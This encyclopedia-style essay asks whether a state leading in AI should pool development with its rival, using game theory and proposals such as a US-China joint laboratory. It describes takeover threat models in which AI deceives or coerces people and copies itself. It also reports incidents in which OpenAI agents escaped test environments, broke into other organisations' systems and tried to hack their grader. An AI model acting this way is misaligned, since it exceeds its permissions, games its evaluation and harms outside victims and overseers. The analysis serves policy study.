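# Shared misalignment risk as a reason for leading AI states to pool development

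## The choice facing a state that leads in AI

Researchers in AI and international security have asked what a state should do when it leads in AI, a rival is close behind, and neither knows how to make the most powerful systems reliably safe. One answer is that the two states should build those systems together. A serious failure of control over advanced AI would hurt both states, whichever caused it, and a race between them could make such a failure more likely. Even a purely self-interested leader might therefore have reason to share the technology with its rival. Most writing on the subject assumes the leader is the United States and the rival is China.

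### Misalignment and loss of control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Developers train a modern system on large amounts of data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can end up with goals they did not intend, which is called misalignment. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but it becomes a matter for governments with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is uncertain whether or when anyone will build superintelligence.

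In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask whether states could have a selfish interest in halting work on superintelligence. They write that such a system might escape human control by deceiving, manipulating or coercing people, or by copying and improving itself without their help. Once people lose control, nobody can correct or stop a misaligned AI, and every state suffers.

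The harm from misalignment spreads to every state because a system that pursues aims nobody gave it, unlike a missile aimed by its owner, has no particular reason to spare the country that built it. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat loss of control as a public harm that threatens "the developer and rival alike". *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) adds that if the most capable AI is also the most powerful weapon in existence, and it escapes control, then the AI, rather than any government, holds the decisive military advantage.

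Small misalignment failures have already crossed borders. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents from the American company OpenAI escaped their test environments. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. This was not loss of control in the sense above, because the company was still able to pause training and cancel a release, and did both. The incidents show that one country's misaligned AI can have victims in another, but they are poor evidence on whether a much larger failure would hit leader and rival equally hard.

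### Three options

A leading state can develop advanced AI without its rival and try to get there first. This is roughly what the United States does now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the models, and American companies decide, within American law, who may use them. The US government could order those companies to stop, but it could not order a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou to do the same. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), wants the United States to pursue this approach further and widen its lead.

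Mutual limits are an agreement to slow, cap or halt development while each side keeps its own projects and the systems it builds. For example, both governments could cap the computing power that their laboratories spend on developing new models, while everyone went on using existing ones. Parrack gives such a cap as an example of "pacing", which means slowing down so that safety work can keep up, although Parrack's own question is whether the United States could risk slowing down at all. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, proposed a stricter limit in October 2025, calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Under any of these agreements, each state can stop its own work and demand that the other stop too, but either can start again. Such an agreement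 may also lock in which state leads. Salib, writing without Goldstein in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Pooling means that the leader and its rival develop advanced AI jointly and both get the result. Goldstein and Salib imagine a merger of a top American laboratory with a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, under the name "OpenSeek". Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values, and the two states would divide the computing power for running the models about equally. Goldstein and Salib do not specify who could order a halt. But if both countries depended on a single training run, stopping it would stop both of them at once, which neither of the other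 options offers. That condition would be hard to meet, because either state might keep a second project at home.

Two states can share every safety test and every technique for controlling AI without pooling development. They can still race, because each keeps its best model to itself. Pooling is a large sacrifice for the leader because it means giving up the winner's advantage. This advantage is how much better it is for a state to reach superintelligence safely itself than for its rival to reach it safely.

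### Two games

Game theory gives a simple explanation of why two states might race even when both would rather not. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care most about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who left alone would be worse off.

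Each of two states can either race or hold back. The tables below list the leader's payoff first and the rival's second, and the numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
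|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the leader gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the leader gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the leader either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued along these lines against a one-sided halt. According to Roussel and colleagues, it warned that stopping would give China an enormous advantage and cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars.

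The other table is a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races.

| Trust game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Leader races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the 3s and 4s have changed places. A state whose rival holds back now does best by holding back as well, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to race will still race. Each state therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back, which inspection or a record of kept promises might provide. In the prisoner's dilemma, such assurance doesn't help, and it does harm if it convinces a state that it can safely exploit its rival's restraint. Restraint there requires a change in the payoffs, such as a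 penalty for cheating.

A state that races against a restrained rival will probably win, but it may win with a misaligned, unsafe system. If that danger is large enough, winning is worth less to the state than shared restraint. The winner's advantage still makes racing more attractive, because a state that dreads living under its rival's superintelligence will accept more danger to avoid it.

The tables treat the two states as equals, but a leader with a long head start has better odds in a race than its pursuer and may have less need to hurry. They also combine mutual limits and pooling into one choice, "holds back", because a state can cheat on either, by breaking a cap or by running a secret project alongside the joint laboratory. They can show a leader why restraint is difficult, but not whether pooling is a better form of restraint than a cap.

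### Where the United States and China stand

The size of the American lead affects how much the United States would give up by pooling development and how much time it could spend on caution. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines many tests into a capabilities index. In its data up to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. An American model still held the record in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

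The newest estimates mostly compare closed American models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December. The increase is due entirely to the passage of time, since a lag measured this way grows every day until the next release reduces it. The gap is larger on cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. It scored 160 against 171 for the leaders, though they caution that some scores rest on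 only a few tests. Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts Chinese laboratories in general six to nine months behind American ones.

The public evidence suggests an American lead of three to nine months, but the true lead could be longer or shorter. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lead longer than it looks. Chinese companies also keep some of their weights private, and a comparison limited to open models leaves those out. A government deciding whether to pool development would want to know what both sides have inside their laboratories, which public scores do not show.

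Today's gap is also hard to use for judging a change of policy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If American laboratories slowed down, some of that supply would slow too, and China might catch up more slowly than the gap in months implies. But Parrack warns that a rival who stole the weights or the key algorithms could erase much or all of the lead overnight.

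The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Parrack puts the present ratio at about nine to one and regards it as the real American advantage, because computing power lets a country both do research faster and put more AI to work. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has around 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

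The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib describe would divide the computing power for running its models about equally between the two countries. If that rule covered all the computing power both countries own, a United States that started with nine-tenths of the total would end up with half. By pooling, it would then give up a good deal more than a few months of research.

### The argument in three steps

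The shared-danger argument for pooling is that a misalignment catastrophe would harm both the leader and its rival, and that racing makes one more likely. Racing pushes each side into corner-cutting, which means giving up safety work or testing to move faster than a competitor. Pooling would remove that pressure by ending the race. On this argument, the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is higher if the states race (the race risk) than if they pool (the joint risk), and the leader should pool when the reduction in risk is worth more to it than the winner's advantage it gives up.

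Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. A misalignment disaster might be severe but regional, harming mainly the state whose systems caused it. Or it might be fully shared but have little effect on the leading state's decision, if that state thinks a disaster is improbable or that a world run by its rival would be nearly as bad.

The link between racing and danger is also disputed. Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, disagree about speed. Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to skimp on safety and security, with consequences that grow as the systems advance. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger lies in a long period in which neither state knows what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be steadier. Both could be right,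 because Kreps is concerned with miscalculation between governments, which is a different hazard from misalignment. Parrack's observation that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months challenges the link more directly. If haste causes delays, a competitor has a selfish reason to be careful, and racing may add less risk than the argument for pooling depends on.

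Finally, pooling might not end the race. Either state could secretly keep a better model, or a third country or a company outside the project could compete with it. And if a cap on development reduced the pressure to race just as well, the shared danger would give the leader a reason to slow down without giving it a reason to share its model with its rival.

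## The case for pooling development with the rival

The case for pooling goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes several projects close to building superintelligence, with a large reward for whichever finishes first. Each project has a reason to cut corners, so all of them become less safe. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's notes on the book, lists the benefits Bostrom expected if the projects collaborated instead. They would take more care and share more ideas about safety, progress would be slower, conflict over the race would do less damage, and the gains would be shared more equally.

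Bostrom also thought rivals might agree on a division more easily than people expect, because extra wealth matters less to those who already have plenty. This argument is more convincing for wealth than for military power, since a state's security depends on its strength relative to its rival. He advised starting early, while nobody knows who would gain most from a deal. The United States already knows it is probably ahead, which makes an equal deal harder for it to accept.

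A state has a motive to rush because it gains more by finishing first than it would if its rival did. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even when a competitor finishes first. Suppose a state values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. It has a 50% chance of finishing first, and there is a 10% chance of catastrophe whoever does. Skipping some safety tests would raise its chance of finishing first to 60% and the chance of catastrophe to 15%. With the tests, the state can expect 0.90 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 54. Without them, it can expect 0.85 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = 57.8, so it skips them. If the two states instead agree to share the benefits, and each gets 60 whoever finishes first, the state can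 expect 54 with the tests and 51 without them, so keeping them is in its own interest.

Sharing the technology without sharing the benefits could have the opposite effect. Bostrom's paper is mostly about developers publishing their code and research, which he expected to make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them are near the front, and a leader that pauses soon loses its place. A leader might need six months to build and test controls after its system is otherwise finished, or its safe version might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. It can stay ahead despite such delays and handicaps only if nobody is close behind. Giving its model to a rival that has its own project could therefore make the race more dangerous, and pooling avoids this only if the two projects actually merge.

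If the leading states pooled development, their joint project could be more cautious than either state can be now. Bostrom pointed out that a large coalition with a big lead in technology or computing power could accept slower, safer systems and still stay ahead. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 82% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States or China since 2022, so a project that combined the two countries' shares would have few serious competitors.

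### The joint laboratory

In April 2025, Goldstein and Salib made a specific proposal for collaboration, starting from the military balance. The winner of an AI race might gain unassailable dominance, and the loser could face annihilation if war broke out. The race could also turn violent before anyone won, because a state falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. They therefore want both countries to get transformative AI at the same time, which would roughly preserve the current balance of power.

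Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament, the usual remedy for an arms race, as a "nonstarter" for AI. In the New START treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic nuclear missile launchers. Such cuts partly pay for themselves, because a state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and the models with military uses would also speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth. A state that gave them up would lose more at home than it saved.

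Sharing is also easier because a trained model is computer code, which one country can use without leaving less for another. If the United States built the best model in the world, it could send China a copy at almost no cost, and China would catch up at once. If each side always did this, neither could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best AI. But the leader would have to give up the advantage of being ahead.

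A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either state could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. Bostrom made a similar point in 2017, arguing that a developer that can return to secrecy at will has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. To make sharing credible, Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world. It would offer the highest pay and use government money to build the world's largest stock of computing power. To cheat, a state would need a secret project that could outperform this laboratory. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead, each government would know that it had the best model available.

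The merger would also change the effect of leaks. When researchers at competing companies swap ideas at a party in Silicon Valley, the leak hurts their employers. The same conversation between an American and a Chinese researcher in a joint laboratory would help both countries.

After training, each country would get its own tuned version of the model and about half the computing power for running it. The equal split matters because the same model is worth much more to a country that can run more copies of it. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a state with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival, where the state could run only one copy for every 10,000 the rival runs. Chips, unlike code, cannot be copied for free, so this part of the plan would require the leader to give up something scarce.

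### How much of the proposal rests on misalignment

Goldstein and Salib devote almost all of their essay to the balance of power and discuss misalignment in two paragraphs near the end. They argue that a race encourages corner-cutting, and that a joint laboratory could develop AI more responsibly and monitor it for safety.

The proposal would survive without the misalignment argument, since it depends more on the balance of power. Goldstein and Salib write that even if the systems turn out to be controllable, each superpower still faces an existential threat from the other getting them first. The danger of misalignment is a reason to end the race, but it doesn't justify making two tuned versions or dividing computing power equally, which are meant to stop either country from dominating the other.

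The shared risk of misalignment should be the most persuasive part of the case to a leader that is confident of winning, because winning does not protect it from its own misaligned system. Such a leader may not be much moved by the prospect of coming second, although it should still worry that a desperate rival will attack. Goldstein and Salib develop the misalignment part of the case least.

Their two arguments can also conflict. The laboratory solves the credibility problem by staying ahead of every other project. If a third country or a secret national project started to catch up, the laboratory would have to move faster or lose the lead that the arrangement depends on.

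### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop the argument from loss of control much further. The title refers to proposals for the United States to race to superintelligence through a programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises behind those proposals and argue that these premises make racing self-defeating.

States have an urgent reason to race to superintelligence only if two premises hold. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the race, says this explicitly. The second is that states understand the stakes, act rationally and put their own survival first.

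If an AI could defeat a rival's armed forces, it could also defeat its own country's, so losing control of it would be as bad as anything a state can suffer.

If the same premise is true, loss of control is also more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would build comparable systems themselves, or see the danger coming and interfere. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden leap, for instance because AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Staying in control is also hardest during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on far stronger ones, and developers have very little time to replace them. Racing makes this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control.

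Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that do not depend on misalignment. A rival might attack the project before it is finished, and the few people in charge of a working superintelligence might overpower their own country's institutions. If that happened in the United States, it could end the liberal democracy that the programme was meant to defend.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who wants to race for military dominance, because they cannot easily dismiss the danger of losing control without also doubting that superintelligence would bring dominance. But it does not establish how large that danger is. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet later conclude that its probability is high. Their reasoning supports the weaker claim that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence brings a decisive advantage than if it does not. A leader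 who started with a very low estimate could accept every step of the argument and still think the risk worth taking.

A substantial risk also doesn't stop a race by itself, as their example shows. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards that as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. It will hold back only if something, such as a reliable agreement, brings the chance that China will build one below 10%.

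Katzke and Futerman therefore model the situation as a trust game. In their version, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If a state thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will hold back, it can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This illustrates their claim that even inspections that are far from perfect could keep both sides out of a race. But the threshold is low because mutual restraint scores 10, and a state that saw less difference between restraint and racing would need more assurance.

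### How cooperation changes the game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and revise them one at a time until they form a trust game. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They ask readers to give little weight to the payoff numbers beyond their order.

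| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Doubting the winner's prize | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Adding cooperation | 5, 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff for a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. One is takeover by misaligned AI. Others, such as a preventive war or the misuse of a perfectly obedient system, could happen even if researchers solved alignment. Racing also undermines safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. And tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

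The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not end up dominant. Dominance might require a very large lead, and rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centres. The winner might also lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

Finally, the payoff for neither state racing rises from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would reduce the risks of AI development and could do so without raising the risk of war.

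This last change matters most. With the payoff for a mutual race at 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. With the payoff for racing alone at 3, a state does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Raising the value of mutual restraint to 5 turns the game into a trust game, and would have done so without the other changes, because 5 is more than the original payoff of 4 for racing alone. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how much good cooperation would do.

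Even without the extra benefits of cooperation, the danger of misalignment could have the same effect if it were large enough to push the payoff for racing alone below 3.

A leader would still have to decide what to do about a rival that seems determined to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

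### From cooperation to pooling

Neither pair of authors proposes that the United States and China build superintelligence together. Katzke and Futerman want each country to refrain from building it and to check that the other does too. They mention a single international project only as others' suggestion. Their shorter article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), calls for talks between the two governments and possibly an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The forms of cooperation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss include common safety rules, joint safety research and an agreement not to build AGI for now. A leading state persuaded by these arguments could choose mutual limits and keep its own models.

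Pooling is justified only if it is also better for the leader than mutual limits. To extend Katzke and Futerman's example, suppose an inspected halt left a 5% chance that China would build superintelligence anyway, and a joint project had a 7% chance of losing control. Pooling would be safer than going alone, which carries a 10% risk, but less safe than the halt. The leader would prefer to pool only if the joint risk were lower, the halt less reliable, or the benefits of superintelligence large enough to outweigh the extra risk.

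Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because they think advanced AI is too useful for either country to give up. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. But they think states could forgo superintelligence and keep the rest of AI, since a project to build it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and no economy depends on it yet. If they are right, Goldstein and Salib's objection to disarmament would be much weaker, unless the greatest civilian benefits would come from superintelligence itself or ordinary systems develop into it without a clear line at which to stop. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with much less computing power.

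Pooling also has to end the race. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the gains would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and that makes it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Merging two laboratories would not create a monopoly unless both governments also stopped everyone else from developing AGI. Forethought prefers an American-led project to an equal merger, and bases its model on Intelsat, the international venture that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Countries outside the project would receive a broad share of the benefits. Forethought expects this arrangement to carry significantly less catastrophic risk than a purely American project. The leader would also give up much less than under Goldstein and Salib's plan.

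In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests another way to share the benefits, in which companies could develop AGI with shareholders from all over the world. He offers this tentatively, as an option to compare with others. According to *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, spreading the payoffs more widely would give outsiders less reason to undermine the project or compete with it. Bostrom's 2017 paper describes the same mechanism, which does not require the leader to share its model.

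A stake in American companies might be enough to slow China down if it mainly feared missing out on the wealth. If it feared American domination, shares would do little to reassure it, and it would want the model itself and the computing power to run it. The case for pooling is therefore strongest if the rival is racing because it fears domination and neither side would trust the other to keep an agreement to halt development.

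## The case for keeping the lead, alone or with allies

Misalignment can also be a reason for the leader to share nothing and widen its lead. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would harm every country, every country's safety depends on how careful the developer is, and a developer can be careful without losing its lead only while no rival is about to overtake it.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and its system needs five more months of testing and repair before anyone can use it safely. The leader can do that work and still be three months ahead of its rival. With a two-month lead, it would have to skip some of the work or come second.

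A leader that gave its model to a rival with its own project would have no lead left to use, as Bostrom's warning about openness implies. The argument also applies to a full merger only under a further assumption, perhaps that the rival would cheat or that a superintelligence partly under Beijing's control would be nearly as bad as one that nobody controlled.

### Aschenbrenner and the coalition of democracies

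The idea that the United States should race for a decisive lead became prominent in 2024. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, mainly credits two essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Aschenbrenner expected very fast progress once AI systems took over AI research. He thought a comfortable lead would let the United States use part of that lead to work on alignment during this period, which a neck-and-neck race would not allow. He wanted a coalition of democracies behind the American project. The coalition would later offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects.

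In Amodei's 2024 essay, a coalition of democracies similarly first gains "robust military superiority" and then distributes the benefits of powerful AI "to a wider and wider group of countries" that support its strategy for promoting democracy.

Both plans share the gains, as pooling would, but only after the coalition has won. By then the winner no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so a rival has to trust a promise that nobody could enforce. The offer may win over small countries that had no chance of building superintelligence, but it is much less likely to stop China from trying to build it.

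Mateusz also doubts that a lead would bring the power both essays expect. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. A race that gave neither side a decisive advantage could end in something like the Cold War's nuclear stand-off, with both states worse off than before. This weakens the case for racing to dominate, but it does not necessarily weaken the safety argument, because a lead too short to make conquest possible may still leave enough time to finish testing.

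### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei supported keeping the lead but wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

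Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". Amodei thought "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

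Amodei's essay also says that pacing should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP [Chinese Communist Party]-associated projects will pull ahead". Those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (also quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Even if the projects avoided those risks, Amodei adds, they could dominate democracies militarily.

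Amodei accepts that misalignment is a shared danger and concludes that the more careful side must stay in front. But that side can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and public evidence suggests an American lead of three to nine months, which would run out before the extra year or two of alignment work was done. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a slowdown in America would also slow China, so the lead might last somewhat longer. If each month of American slowdown delayed China by a third of a month, a six-month lead would last nine months, which is still less than a year.

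Amodei's requests about China would help make up the difference. In his essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted the government to act against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, and unauthorised distillation. By his reasoning, each month that these measures delay China gives American companies another month to work on alignment.

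The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, keeps both halves of this position. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. Most of the essay concerns American law, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

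Amodei does not propose building AI with China. Shultz reports that in a CBS News interview, Amodei would say only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioterrorism weapons. A broader deal would ask China to slow down while the United States withheld the chips China needs to catch up. Beijing would probably refuse, as Salib expects, and its commerce ministry has already called the September essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony".

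Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which favours an international slowdown (Plan A in its *AI 2040*), thinks Amodei greatly underestimates how long safety will take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. Lifland thinks it should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

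Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long alignment will take. If it takes a few months, the United States' present lead is long enough. If it takes a year or two, the United States would probably need effective chip controls to extend that lead. If Lifland is right that it will take many years, no lead the United States could plausibly build would be long enough.

### A project of allies

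A leader could also extend its lead by pooling resources with friendly countries. The philosopher William MacAskill set out such a plan for Forethought, published in January 2026. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and eventually superintelligence.

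Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with a draft treaty, sets the threshold at 10^27 operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. A member could exceed that threshold only with the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Non-member countries that also refrained from such training would receive shares in the project, low-cost but restricted access to its models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any country that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

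The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the nine founders, or the United States alone, could therefore block a major decision. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, but the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centres. MacAskill includes the switches to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had AGI. They could presumably also help stop a misaligned system, if someone noticed the problem in time.

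MacAskill's plan leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. He would invite China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier. He also prefers democracies because he thinks they are more likely to reflect on moral questions and to compromise. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single one, since each member will demand protection from the others.

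Membership would give China money and some influence but very little control. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to make a major decision even if everyone else opposed it. If China feared American domination, these terms, like shares in American companies, would do little to reassure it.

MacAskill sees both advantages and drawbacks in a multinational project compared with a purely American one. Allies would restrain the United States, which lowers the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The project would also be more legitimate and more likely to share its benefits formally. By combining several countries' resources, it might gain a larger lead, which would give it more room to pause and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military systems. But it would be more bureaucratic, so it could fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions that end in AI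 takeover. Its secrets would also be harder to keep with more participants.

Three of these points directly concern misalignment. A larger lead would reduce the danger, while bureaucracy and theft would increase it. MacAskill does not quantify any of these effects. He tentatively prefers the allied project, but writes in a footnote to the treaty version that he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely both that AI research will speed up only moderately once AI systems do it themselves and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

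### Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and MacAskill all assume that a country with time to spare will use it for safety, but the country could also use it to get further ahead.

MacAskill's project would begin by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it would be decisively ahead and could go slowly at crucial moments. He acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner and says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control. The trade makes some sense, because once AI systems can do safety research themselves, an extra month late in development should produce far more of it than an extra month now. But the project would gain this benefit only if it actually stopped when the time came, and its members would by then have spent enormous sums on going faster, which could make stopping harder.

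No single company in the United States today can decide to use the national lead to slow down. If Anthropic paused for six months, American competitors would probably overtake it long before a Chinese one did. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview from shortly after Amodei's first essay, Leicht and Singer (2026) agree that companies would have to act together. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refused, the risk would remain almost as high. The government could require all of them to slow down, but President Trump had shown no interest in doing so, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

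Companies also have strong reasons not to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei replies in the second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true in some cases but not others. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so a company that seeks the lead in order to be careful with it speeds everyone up in the meantime.

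The clearest recent case of a leading company giving up time for safety was unplanned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that waits for an accident before using its lead to slow down is relying on that accident being small.

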